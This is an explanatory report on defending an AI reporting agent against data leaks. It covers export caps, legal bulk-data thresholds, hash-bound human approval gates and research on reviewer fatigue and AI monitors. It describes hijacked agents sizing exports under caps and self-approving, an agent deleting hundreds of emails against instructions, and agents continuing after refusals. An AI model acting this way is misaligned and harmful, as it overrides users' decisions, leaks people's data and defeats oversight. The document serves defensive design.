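An attacker who knew the cap could have stayed below it, and this one had looked up the existing limits. The token-bucket formula then gives the worst case, where t is the time until someone cuts off access. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, about eight days after the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's account. With B = 100 customers and r = 50 a day, at most 100 + 50 × 8 = 500 customers' cases could have left. An alert at the first refused request might have reduced this further by getting access cut off sooner.

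Even 500 cases could have done serious damage. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and access keys, which they searched for in the text after stealing it. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. At 40 bytes each, the tokens would total about 4 KB, so an attacker able to search the cases before exporting them could have taken every token under a very strict byte cap. Cloudflare replaced the tokens and began replacing the credentials for its outside services every week, which limits how long a stolen credential is useful.

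Caps at individual companies also would not have revealed the scale of the campaign. The Record cites a Google estimate that the campaign may have affected more than 700 companies. Only Salesloft or Salesforce could have added up the chatbot's reads across all of them.

### How the law defines "bulk"

Governments face the same choices when they regulate large transfers of personal data. The US Department of Justice rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect in April 2025, bans or restricts deals that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, bulk access to Americans' sensitive data.

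The definition of "bulk", which CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* reproduces, counts people or devices instead of bytes. It adds together all transactions between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months, so splitting a sale into small deliveries doesn't lower the count. The thresholds depend on the kind of data. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* gives the thresholds for health and financial data, and Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data” and National Security* gives the one for identifiers.

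| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |
| Government-related data | None: any amount counts |

Occidental College adds that the rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. A gateway should likewise count encrypted records in full, because it can't verify who holds the key.

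Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) explains the last row of the table, which reflects the fact that small leaks can do great harm. The Department of Justice cites an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, which tracked 38,474 location signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. A file on those 189 devices would fall well below the 1,000-device threshold, but it would contain over 38,000 records, so it matters a lot whether a limit counts devices or records.

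China's thresholds for sending personal data abroad are also based on the number of people whose data is sent, but the count restarts each 1 January. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2024 rules, most companies need no special procedure to export the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people. From 100,000 people, they need a standard contract or a certification, and from one million, they need a government security assessment. For sensitive personal data, the assessment is required from 10,000 people. It is also required for any amount of data that the state classes as "important".

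Because the Chinese count restarts each January, a company could send data on 99,999 people on 31 December and on another 99,999 the next day without reaching the lowest threshold. Both transfers would count together under the American rule's rolling period. The American rule adds up only transactions between the same two parties, which leaves a different gap, although it separately prohibits evasion.

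These thresholds are far too high to use as caps for a reporting agent. A company with 9,000 customers could send out every customer's financial records without reaching the American threshold. But the laws' structure is worth copying. They count people, set lower limits for more sensitive data, use a rolling period, and allow none of the most dangerous data through without a separate decision.

### Setting a cap from past reports

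The best guide for setting a cap on a regular report is the report's history. Suppose the managers' version lists customers with cancelled orders or disputed bills, and the company counts the distinct customers in each of the past year's 52 weekly reports. In the 40 ordinary weeks, the report typically lists 12 customers and never more than 18. In the 12 month-end weeks, when late bills come up for review, it typically lists 36 and never more than 42.

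A single cap for the whole year has to allow for the month-end peak. Adding about 20% to the highest count gives a cap of 50 customers, so in an ordinary week a hijacked agent could add 38 customers to the usual 12. With separate caps of 22 for ordinary weeks and 50 for month-end, it could add only 10 in an ordinary week and 14 at month-end. Over a year of 40 ordinary weeks and 12 month-end weeks, the maximum number of extra customers falls from 1,688 (40 × 38 + 12 × 14) to 568 (40 × 10 + 12 × 14). The gateway should take the date from its own clock, so the agent cannot claim that it is month-end.

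Even 10 extra customers a week add up, so the company also needs a cap over a longer period. If past reports never named more than 150 distinct customers in a quarter, a quarterly cap of 180 would stop an agent that added 10 new ones every week. In a typical quarter with 120 distinct customers, the agent would reach the cap after about six weeks if all the usual customers had appeared by then, and later otherwise.

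A new agent has no history. The 14 days of dry runs that Nylas recommends would help, but if they don't include a month-end, the first large report would exceed the cap. Older reports that staff wrote by hand are a better source if they exist. For a report with a fixed layout, the company may not need history, because a table of six regional totals should always have six rows.

The cap has to rise as the business grows, but the gateway shouldn't raise it automatically based on recent traffic, because an agent that leaked slightly more each week would gradually make the leak look normal. A person should review the cap every few months, using only reports that someone has confirmed were legitimate.

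### What to do when a report exceeds the cap

The gateway can hold the report, trim it or ask someone to approve it. Holding is the safest default for the weekly report, since a delay of a few hours rarely matters. The gateway keeps the whole message and alerts the person responsible. It should also hold the agent's later exports of the same data, because otherwise the agent could send the data in smaller messages.

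Trimming a report lets part of it go out on time, but the result can mislead readers. If the gateway kept only the first 22 customers, the managers might think that only 22 had disputed their bills. A hijacked agent could also leak particular customers' details by listing them first. It is safer to drop a whole section by a fixed rule, such as removing the customer list and sending the regional totals with a note that the list is missing. The trimmed report still has to pass the other checks.

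Asking a person to approve a report that exceeds the cap makes sense when the excess has a plausible explanation, such as a product recall that led to 60 cancelled orders in one week. The person needs to see the count, the usual range and which customers are new. They should approve only that report and leave the cap unchanged.

Whichever response the company chooses, the gateway should tell the agent only that the export is on hold. If an error message gave the limit as 22 customers, a hijacked agent could size its next export to stay within it.

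## What a human approval must cover

When a report exceeds a cap or would go to someone outside the reader set, the gateway holds it at an approval gate. The report cannot go out until a person approves it, and the agent cannot give that approval itself.

### Arrangements that resemble a gate

Telling an agent to ask first is not a gate, because the agent still decides whether to wait. This can fail even without an attacker. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her much larger real inbox filled the agent's context and triggered compaction, which shortens earlier text so that a long session can continue. Yue said her instruction was lost during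 compaction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails before she killed its processes.

Yue attributed the incident to compaction, but she was not sure that fully explained it. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Either way, nothing outside the model enforced her rule. The agent then apologised and saved a new rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acts, but nothing enforces that rule either.

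*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Several let users write rules in plain language, as Claude Code does with a file called CLAUDE.md, and then depend on the model to obey them.

A notification after sending isn't a gate either. It might let the company delete the managers' copies of the weekly report from its own mail server before anyone reads them, but the company couldn't recall the copy that went to Ruth, the auditor.

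A general permission for a tool is easy to mistake for an approval gate because it often starts with a real approval. The agent asks to send a harmless email, and the manager clicks "always allow" to avoid being asked again. The manager has now approved every later email, including one with the customer table attached. Wang and colleagues found that options to remember the user's answer were the most common response options in the products they surveyed. They also found that permissions usually only grow during a session, and that just two systems let users narrow them.

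### A bound approval, step by step

A bound approval is valid only for the exact content, recipients and channel that the reviewer saw. Suppose the agent wants to send Ruth a list of this week's cancelled orders from the sales inbox, which she may not normally receive. If the reviewer approves the request, the agent can send only that list, only to Ruth, and only through the channel the reviewer saw.

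1. The agent places a draft in an outbox, a folder from which it cannot send anything.
2. The gateway freezes the draft. It copies the text and the attachments themselves, not just the file names, so the agent can't overwrite a file later. It also records each recipient's actual address and the channel.
3. The gateway computes a hash of all these items together. Changing a single comma, or one recipient, would produce a different hash.
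4. The head of sales, who is responsible for the inbox, reviews the frozen copy on a page that the gateway generates.
5. If she approves, the gateway stores her decision with the hash, her name and an expiry time, such as four hours later.
6. Just before sending, the gateway recomputes the hash and checks that it matches, that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used it. It then marks the approval as used and passes the message to the mail relay.

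To correct a figure after the fourth step, the agent has to submit a new draft, and the head of sales has to review it again. If she never answers, the message stays unsent. Similarly, in unattended sessions, Amazon's L3M by default treats a disputed action that needs a person's answer as refused.

L3M also has an outbox where an agent with the right permission can leave a letter for agents in another group. Only a separate program, the postmaster, can deliver it. The system fills in the sender and the time, so the agent cannot write under another name. These letters go between agents, but the work is divided the same way as for emails to people.

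Eisenach and colleagues apply the exact-bytes rule to software builds. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve the result, a step L3M calls blessing. L3M hashes the Makefile together with the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where no agent session can write. After any edit, the build will not run until a person blesses the new version.

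Approval to send an email should work only once, because circumstances can change even if the message does not. If the approval were reusable, the agent could resend an old list after the recipient had left the accounting firm or the company had corrected the figures. Reusable approval suits a build, so an approved Makefile can run any number of times.

APPA's approvals work only once. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to the hash of one complete tool call, and the system uses up the approval in the same step that sends the call. The approval does not add Ruth to the inbox's reader set, so next week's list needs a new decision. If the agent starts a helper, the helper cannot use an approval that was waiting for its parent. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a hijacked model cannot forge or reuse an approval if the code around the model works as they assume, but the proof doesn't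 cover the approver's judgment.

A crash can make it harder to ensure that an approval is used only once. If the gateway fails just after the relay accepts a message, it may have no record that the message was sent. Both papers acknowledge this problem, and the usual solution is to give each message an identifier so that the receiving system can detect a repeat. Duplicates matter more for invoices and payment instructions than for Ruth's list, since a second copy of the list gives her no new information.

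### What the reviewer sees

A matching hash shows that the gateway sent the bytes it froze, but not that the reviewer saw all of them. A spreadsheet can have a hidden sheet, an email can contain white text on white, and the URL behind a link labeled "see the full report" can include a customer's balance. The gateway should therefore show full URLs and convert attachments to a format that can't hide content, such as a plain table, before it computes the hash.

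The reviewer also needs facts that are not in the message, such as which sources it drew on, how many customers it covers and what has changed since last week. These should come from the gateway's records. In L3M, the page a person sees includes the agent's own reason for the action. Eisenach and colleagues warn that such a reason can leave out where a value came from or what private data a request carries. An approval page can still show the agent's explanation if it is clearly labeled and placed below the facts.

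Wang and colleagues compare approval designs along six dimensions. The table gives examples from their survey and a reasonable choice for the reporting agent.

| Dimension | Examples in products | Choice for the reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command (Claude Code), a plan (Devin) | A frozen message |
| How much one decision covers | One command, one tool call, a whole session | One message to a fixed set of recipients |
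| What triggers the request | Every action, or only actions that leave a sandbox (Codex) | An export that the automatic rules do not already allow |
| Possible answers | Yes or no (ChatGPT Actions); yes, no or edit (LangChain) | Yes, no or edit |
| How the product limits interruptions | Remembered answers, automatic approval inside a sandbox | Approved templates that expire |
| What the person sees | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions), the raw command (Claude Code), a comparison of old and new text (Devin) | The full message and the gateway's record of its sources |

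If the reviewer edits the message, the gateway has to hash the edited version and send that one, without returning it to the agent. Approving a plan is riskier for exports, because a manager who agrees to "send the auditor a summary of cancelled orders" has approved a message that doesn't exist yet. Plan approval can therefore only be a preliminary step.

In the survey, the rarest kinds of approval had the most informative displays. Products showed full comparisons for file changes and outlines for plans, but often showed only a single line of raw text for everyday requests to run a command. An email gate that copied the command display might show only "send_email to 6 recipients", whether the attachment contained regional totals or the entire customer table.

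Wang and colleagues found some form of approval during a task in 15 of the 21 products. They treat this as evidence that people judge what a user wants more reliably than automated systems do. The evidence is weak, since vendors might also choose approvals because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user. Only experiments on reviewers can show whether people refuse bad exports.

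### When an approved message can still change

Some messages are hard to freeze because part of what they disclose lies outside the message.

Approval of a message to a group address should cover the group's members, because they can change before the message is sent. For example, the head of sales approves a message to the sales managers' group at ten o'clock, an administrator adds a contractor to the group at eleven, and the gateway sends the message at noon. If the hash covered only the group's address, it would still match. The gateway should look up the members when it freezes the draft, show their names to the reviewer and include them in the hash. Before sending, it should look them up again and cancel the approval if anything has changed. It also has to address the message to the individual members, because the mail server would otherwise expand the group again.

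APPA can treat a company directory as a trusted source for these lookups. This doesn't work for a group at the accounting firm, because the company can't see who belongs to it. The gateway should either refuse the group and ask for individual addresses, or tell the reviewer that the readers are unknown.

**Links to editable documents.** The hash covers the link's address but not the document's contents. The agent could link to a harmless document, wait for approval and then paste the customer table into it. To prevent this, the gateway can save a copy that nobody can change, link to that copy, and include its contents and list of permitted readers in the hash. The company can't freeze a page on an outside website, so the reviewer can approve only its address. That is acceptable for a public news story but not for a shared folder that other people control.

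The totals in a recurring weekly report change every Monday, so an approval of exact bytes would never cover the next report. The company can instead approve a template, which consists of the finance director's fixed query, the layout, the six recipients and the schedule. The gateway hashes the template, runs the query and fills in the totals itself. L3M's blessed Makefiles are similar in that the output can vary but the build accepts no arguments from the model.

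The template must not give the agent any space for free text. If it included a "comments" box, the agent could put a customer's name or a password there every week under the same approval. Comments should go through the ordinary checks as a separate message, with a new approval if those checks require one. A template is still a standing permission, so it should expire after a few months. The company should withdraw it early if the query or the data behind it changes.

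Suppose an agent prepares 200 letters telling customers what they owe. The gateway can hash each letter, then hash the list of those hashes. A single approval of the final hash covers the whole batch, and changing any letter cancels the approval. If the reviewer removes one letter, the gateway can compute a new hash for the other 199 without a second review.

Few people will read all 200 letters carefully, and a small sample misses isolated errors. If one letter contains another customer's balance, a random sample of ten has a 5% chance of including it. With five wrong letters, the chance of catching at least one is about 23%. A sample works much better if a sorting error has shifted every balance by one row, because every letter is wrong.

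Software can check all 200 letters. If the gateway fills them in one at a time, and each customer's row has a reader set containing only that customer and the relevant staff, the gateway can confirm that each letter uses only its recipient's row. The reviewer can then focus on the shared wording, the largest balances, any new addresses and whether the company should send the letters at all.

### Who should approve

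The person who asked for the report knows its purpose and is best placed to notice a strange recipient or a missing section, but may have no right to release the data. For example, a sales manager who wants Ruth to see the cancelled orders can't decide for customers whether to release the messages they sent to the inbox in confidence.

The owner of the data, the member of staff responsible for it, can make that decision. The gateway needs approval from the owner of every source whose reader set leaves out at least one recipient. Ruth may receive the order totals but not the inbox, so the list of cancelled orders needs approval from the head of sales but not from the finance director. If Ruth were missing from both reader sets, the gateway would need both approvals.

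APPA supports this arrangement. It can collect several approvals for one call, and each approver has a preset mandate that limits what they may release and to whom. The head of sales might be allowed to release inbox data only to the auditor, so a careless click could not send it to a stranger. APPA also prevents users from approving releases to themselves, so Tom cannot approve his own request for data he may not read.

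A second approver is most useful when the requester may be dishonest or deceived. The employee who ran the malicious prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise would probably have approved its steps too. A colleague who had not received the email would have been more likely to question them. Eisenach and colleagues state the general rule of separation of duties, under which nobody who can create an action may also authorise it. Having two people approve every weekly report would waste their time, so it makes sense to reserve the second approval for large exports, new outside recipients and changes to templates.

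APPA also allows another model to approve actions, and L3M uses a reviewing model before it involves a person. This might save time, but Kravchenko and colleagues accept that such models can make mistakes, so a model's verdict should not replace the owner's decision to release data to someone new.

### Keeping the approval channel away from the agent

An approval gate fails if the agent can approve its own request. Suppose the gateway emailed its requests to the sales inbox and accepted any reply that said "approved". The agent can read that inbox, and an outsider could email it under a forged name. A one-click approval link has a similar weakness, because an agent with a browser could open it. Some mail security products also open links automatically to check them, and could approve an export by accident.

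The reviewer should log in to a page on the gateway, where the agent has no account. An email can tell the reviewer that a request is waiting, but the reviewer should not be able to approve or reject it from the email. If the reviewer has a personal AI assistant that can use her browser while she is logged in, the assistant could click "approve". Requiring her to touch a physical security key for each decision would prevent this.

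In L3M, only a person can run the command that blesses a Makefile, and an agent's file tools can't reach its own permissions. But Eisenach and colleagues write that an agent with L3M's broadest permission can run commands outside the sandbox, and could use them to change its own permissions if a reviewer allowed the command. Keeping the approval records on a separate machine would remove that route.

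The same page should have a button that stops the gateway from sending. A manager could then halt exports from a phone, which Yue could not do with OpenClaw.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it does not require a bound approval for each export. Under the rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

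- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

An approval gate with a stop button would help with several of these. The article requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

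None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A system lawfully on the market before the relevant date need not meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

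A weekly table of regional sales is very unlikely to count as high-risk, but a report on individual staff might. The Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* excludes, for example, a courier company's system that tracks parcels and reports labelling mistakes, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. It includes a law firm's system that scores lawyers on billing hours and how quickly they answer email, then uses the scores to assign work.

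If the sales report ranked each salesperson and managers used the ranking to decide promotions, it would probably be high-risk too. The company would then have to let people question and overrule the ranking itself. A reviewer who checks only an email's contents and recipients would not be doing that.

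## Whether people refuse bad exports when asked

A bound approval ensures that the gateway sends exactly what the reviewer saw, but it protects the data only if the reviewer refuses bad exports. To refuse one, the reviewer has to look at the request, have evidence that something is wrong, understand that evidence and be willing to say no. Each of these is often missing, although a better approval screen helps with some.

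### What a high approval rate shows

Until recently, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users click without reading.

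They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose a share p of requests is bad, and a reviewer approves a share g of the good requests and a share b of the bad ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − p) × g + p × b

Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and the reviewer approves 97% of the good ones. The overall approval rate is then 96.9% if the reviewer refuses every bad request and 97.0% if the reviewer approves them all. The company needs to know what share of bad requests the reviewer approves, but that share has almost no effect on the overall rate.

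Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But they may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

The direct way to measure b is to show people requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

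A data owner might do better than the testers, who were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who had already got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to switch the default to auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. Even allowing generously for all this, 13.6% is far too low for a company to rely on.

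### How closely people read requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, expected to read nothing. These answers are self-reported, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower.

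Reviewers pay more attention to some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% when it is unexpected. That is encouraging for an export gateway that lets routine messages through and rarely requires approval. But a planted instruction can produce a request that looks ordinary, with the usual auditor and a file called report.csv, and a reviewer has no particular reason to look closely at it.

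Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. The gateway should not stop requiring the head of sales's approval just because she has approved ten exports in a row.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

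Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would produce the same pattern, because someone who finds nothing wrong with a change will approve it without commenting. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Even at the end, their reviewers withheld approval more than half the time, so people who look after a project do not simply approve everything.

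Other users avoid approval requests altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Leaks accounted for 17% of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and most of the rest involved overwritten or deleted files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information (a few reports involved both).

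Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are linked, because people who get hundreds of uninformative requests end up allowing everything. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval fails, since people seldom report the cases where a reviewer stopped something. They do show that many users will turn off a control that interrupts them too often. A company can configure its gateway so that users can't turn the control off, but those who would have done so may then approve everything by hand.

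### Four versions of an approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they have better evidence. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
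- The exact-action screen added the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The ledger screen gave the same facts as the log but organised them around what the action would do.

The ledger shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action as recorded by a monitor outside the agent, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. It also links each claim to the events behind it and shows any gaps in the evidence. In the invoice totals example, the ledger shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the instruction to send totals only.

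| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the ledger instead of the plain prompt, approval rates fell by about 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and about 6 points for legitimate ones. The volunteers therefore became better at telling the two apart, rather than just refusing more requests overall.

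Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. With only 20 people per screen, the study was too small to show whether organising the information helps. A company that can't build a ledger would probably get much of the benefit by showing the original instructions and the agent's history.

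Even with the ledger, volunteers approved 7 of 40 requests whose violation was evident from the request itself. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases, and that a diagram of how the file was made might work better.

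Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 actions by coding agents, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The user's original restriction helps because it gives the reviewer a specific rule to apply instead of a general sense of danger.

### Letting the monitor decide

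The statements on the ledger screen were all correct in the experiment. In real use, they would come from the monitor that traces each file's sources. If the monitor missed a violation, the reviewer would see nothing wrong, and a confident but incorrect statement could make the reviewer less careful. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries but have not yet done so.

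They did test the monitor separately, without reviewers. Two small language models carried out office tasks, and in half the runs an attacker had planted instructions. With no check on their actions, the models did something unauthorised in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When the system blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess, these numbers fell to 6 and 7. Completed legitimate tasks fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.

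When some records of the agent's actions were missing, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This seems a better use of a reviewer than asking about violations the gateway could have blocked by itself.

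Anthropic's auto mode also replaces the person, but with a language model. In the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might have treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a model probably overlooks less than a tired person does, but it can mistake a vague remark for consent.

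### Whether people are willing to refuse

A reviewer can read a request, understand it and approve it anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them. These 7, which Yan calls overreach, included buying an airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

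The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the group, including all 7 overreach actions. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), even though people can set rules calmly before the requests arrive. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

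The 35 people in the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

For sending and publishing, 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Two of the overreach actions were in this category, and the table shows how many people approved each when asked.

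| Action outside the task | Decided every action | Model chose when to ask | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The airport call is weak evidence of poor judgment. Yan counts any action the user didn't ask for as overreach, harmful or not, and many travellers would welcome the call. The public post is a better test for exports, because strangers could learn from it that the user may be away from home. Nearly half of the people who had set rules approved the post.

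That comparison is flawed because the last column includes only people who had chosen "ask", and the four who had chosen another rule might have been more cautious. But if all four had refused the post, the approval rate would still have been 15 of 35, or 43%, about twice the rate in the group that decided every action. With the same adjustment, the approval rate for the airport call would be 31 of 35, or 89%, which removes the difference for that action. The groups are small, and Yan's study can't show why people with rules approved more.

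Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them what an assistant should do in similar situations. In 56 cases, people with rules had answered "never" and later had to decide on the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding offer than a general idea. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence of how much protection they provide.

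This is a reason to settle the reporting agent's clear cases by rule instead of asking a person. The agent never needs to post publicly, so the gateway should refuse such posts automatically. But the rules have to be narrow. In Yan's study, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's requests required, and a rule against all outgoing messages would have stopped the assistant from replying to a dinner invitation. A rule that names recipients and types of data avoids much of this.

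A refusal also has to take effect. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If the head of sales refuses to send Ruth the list of cancelled orders, the gateway should hold later exports of the same data, as it does when a report exceeds its cap.

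### When bad exports are rare

Half the requests in the study of approval screens were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study. A real reviewer might see only one bad export in a thousand, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

The best evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people examine fewer objects and become less willing to report finding one.

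These numbers won't carry over exactly, because reading an email is different from searching an X-ray. But a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless reports could easily start to read less of each one. At the ledger screen's experimental rates, an office reviewer who saw 1,000 exports, one of them bad, would refuse about 140 legitimate exports and still have a 24% chance of approving the bad one. Colleagues would soon complain, and the reviewer would probably start to approve more exports, both good and bad.

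Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results. Showing people half the display at a time, recording them on video and making them wait before answering all failed to eliminate the problem, so disabling an approval button for ten seconds may achieve little.

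Mixing in known test cases worked better. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding tests that always contained one of the two letters raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another experiment, all the tests contained the same letter, and people got no better at finding the other letter. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

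A gateway could occasionally show the reviewer a fake request that it would never send, even if approved. The tests would have to vary, with a wrong recipient in one, raw customer rows in another and a balance hidden in a link in a third, since practice on one kind may not help with the rest. They would also measure b, the share of bad exports that the reviewer approves, but this takes many tests. A reviewer who refuses ten out of ten could still approve up to about 26% of bad exports, at 95% confidence. The students saw one test for every three ordinary trials, which would be a lot for a busy manager.

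It may be easier to show people fewer harmless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a reviewer. If one export in 1,000 were bad and automatic rules settled 980 of the others, the bad one would make up 5% of the requests the reviewer saw instead of 0.1%. This works only if the rules don't let the bad export through. The *Consensus* also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out, so the gateway should limit how many requests an agent can make.

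### How trained checkers work

The output checkers in secure research facilities offer a more demanding model of review. One such facility, OpenSAFELY, lets researchers analyse private health records without seeing the raw data. Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) describes the checking process:

1. The researcher applies privacy protections, then fills in a form that explains what each file shows and which protections it has.
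2. Two checkers review the files independently.
3. Each checker approves a file, approves it subject to a change, or rejects it, and gives reasons.
4. If a checker asks for a change, the researcher makes it and submits the file again.

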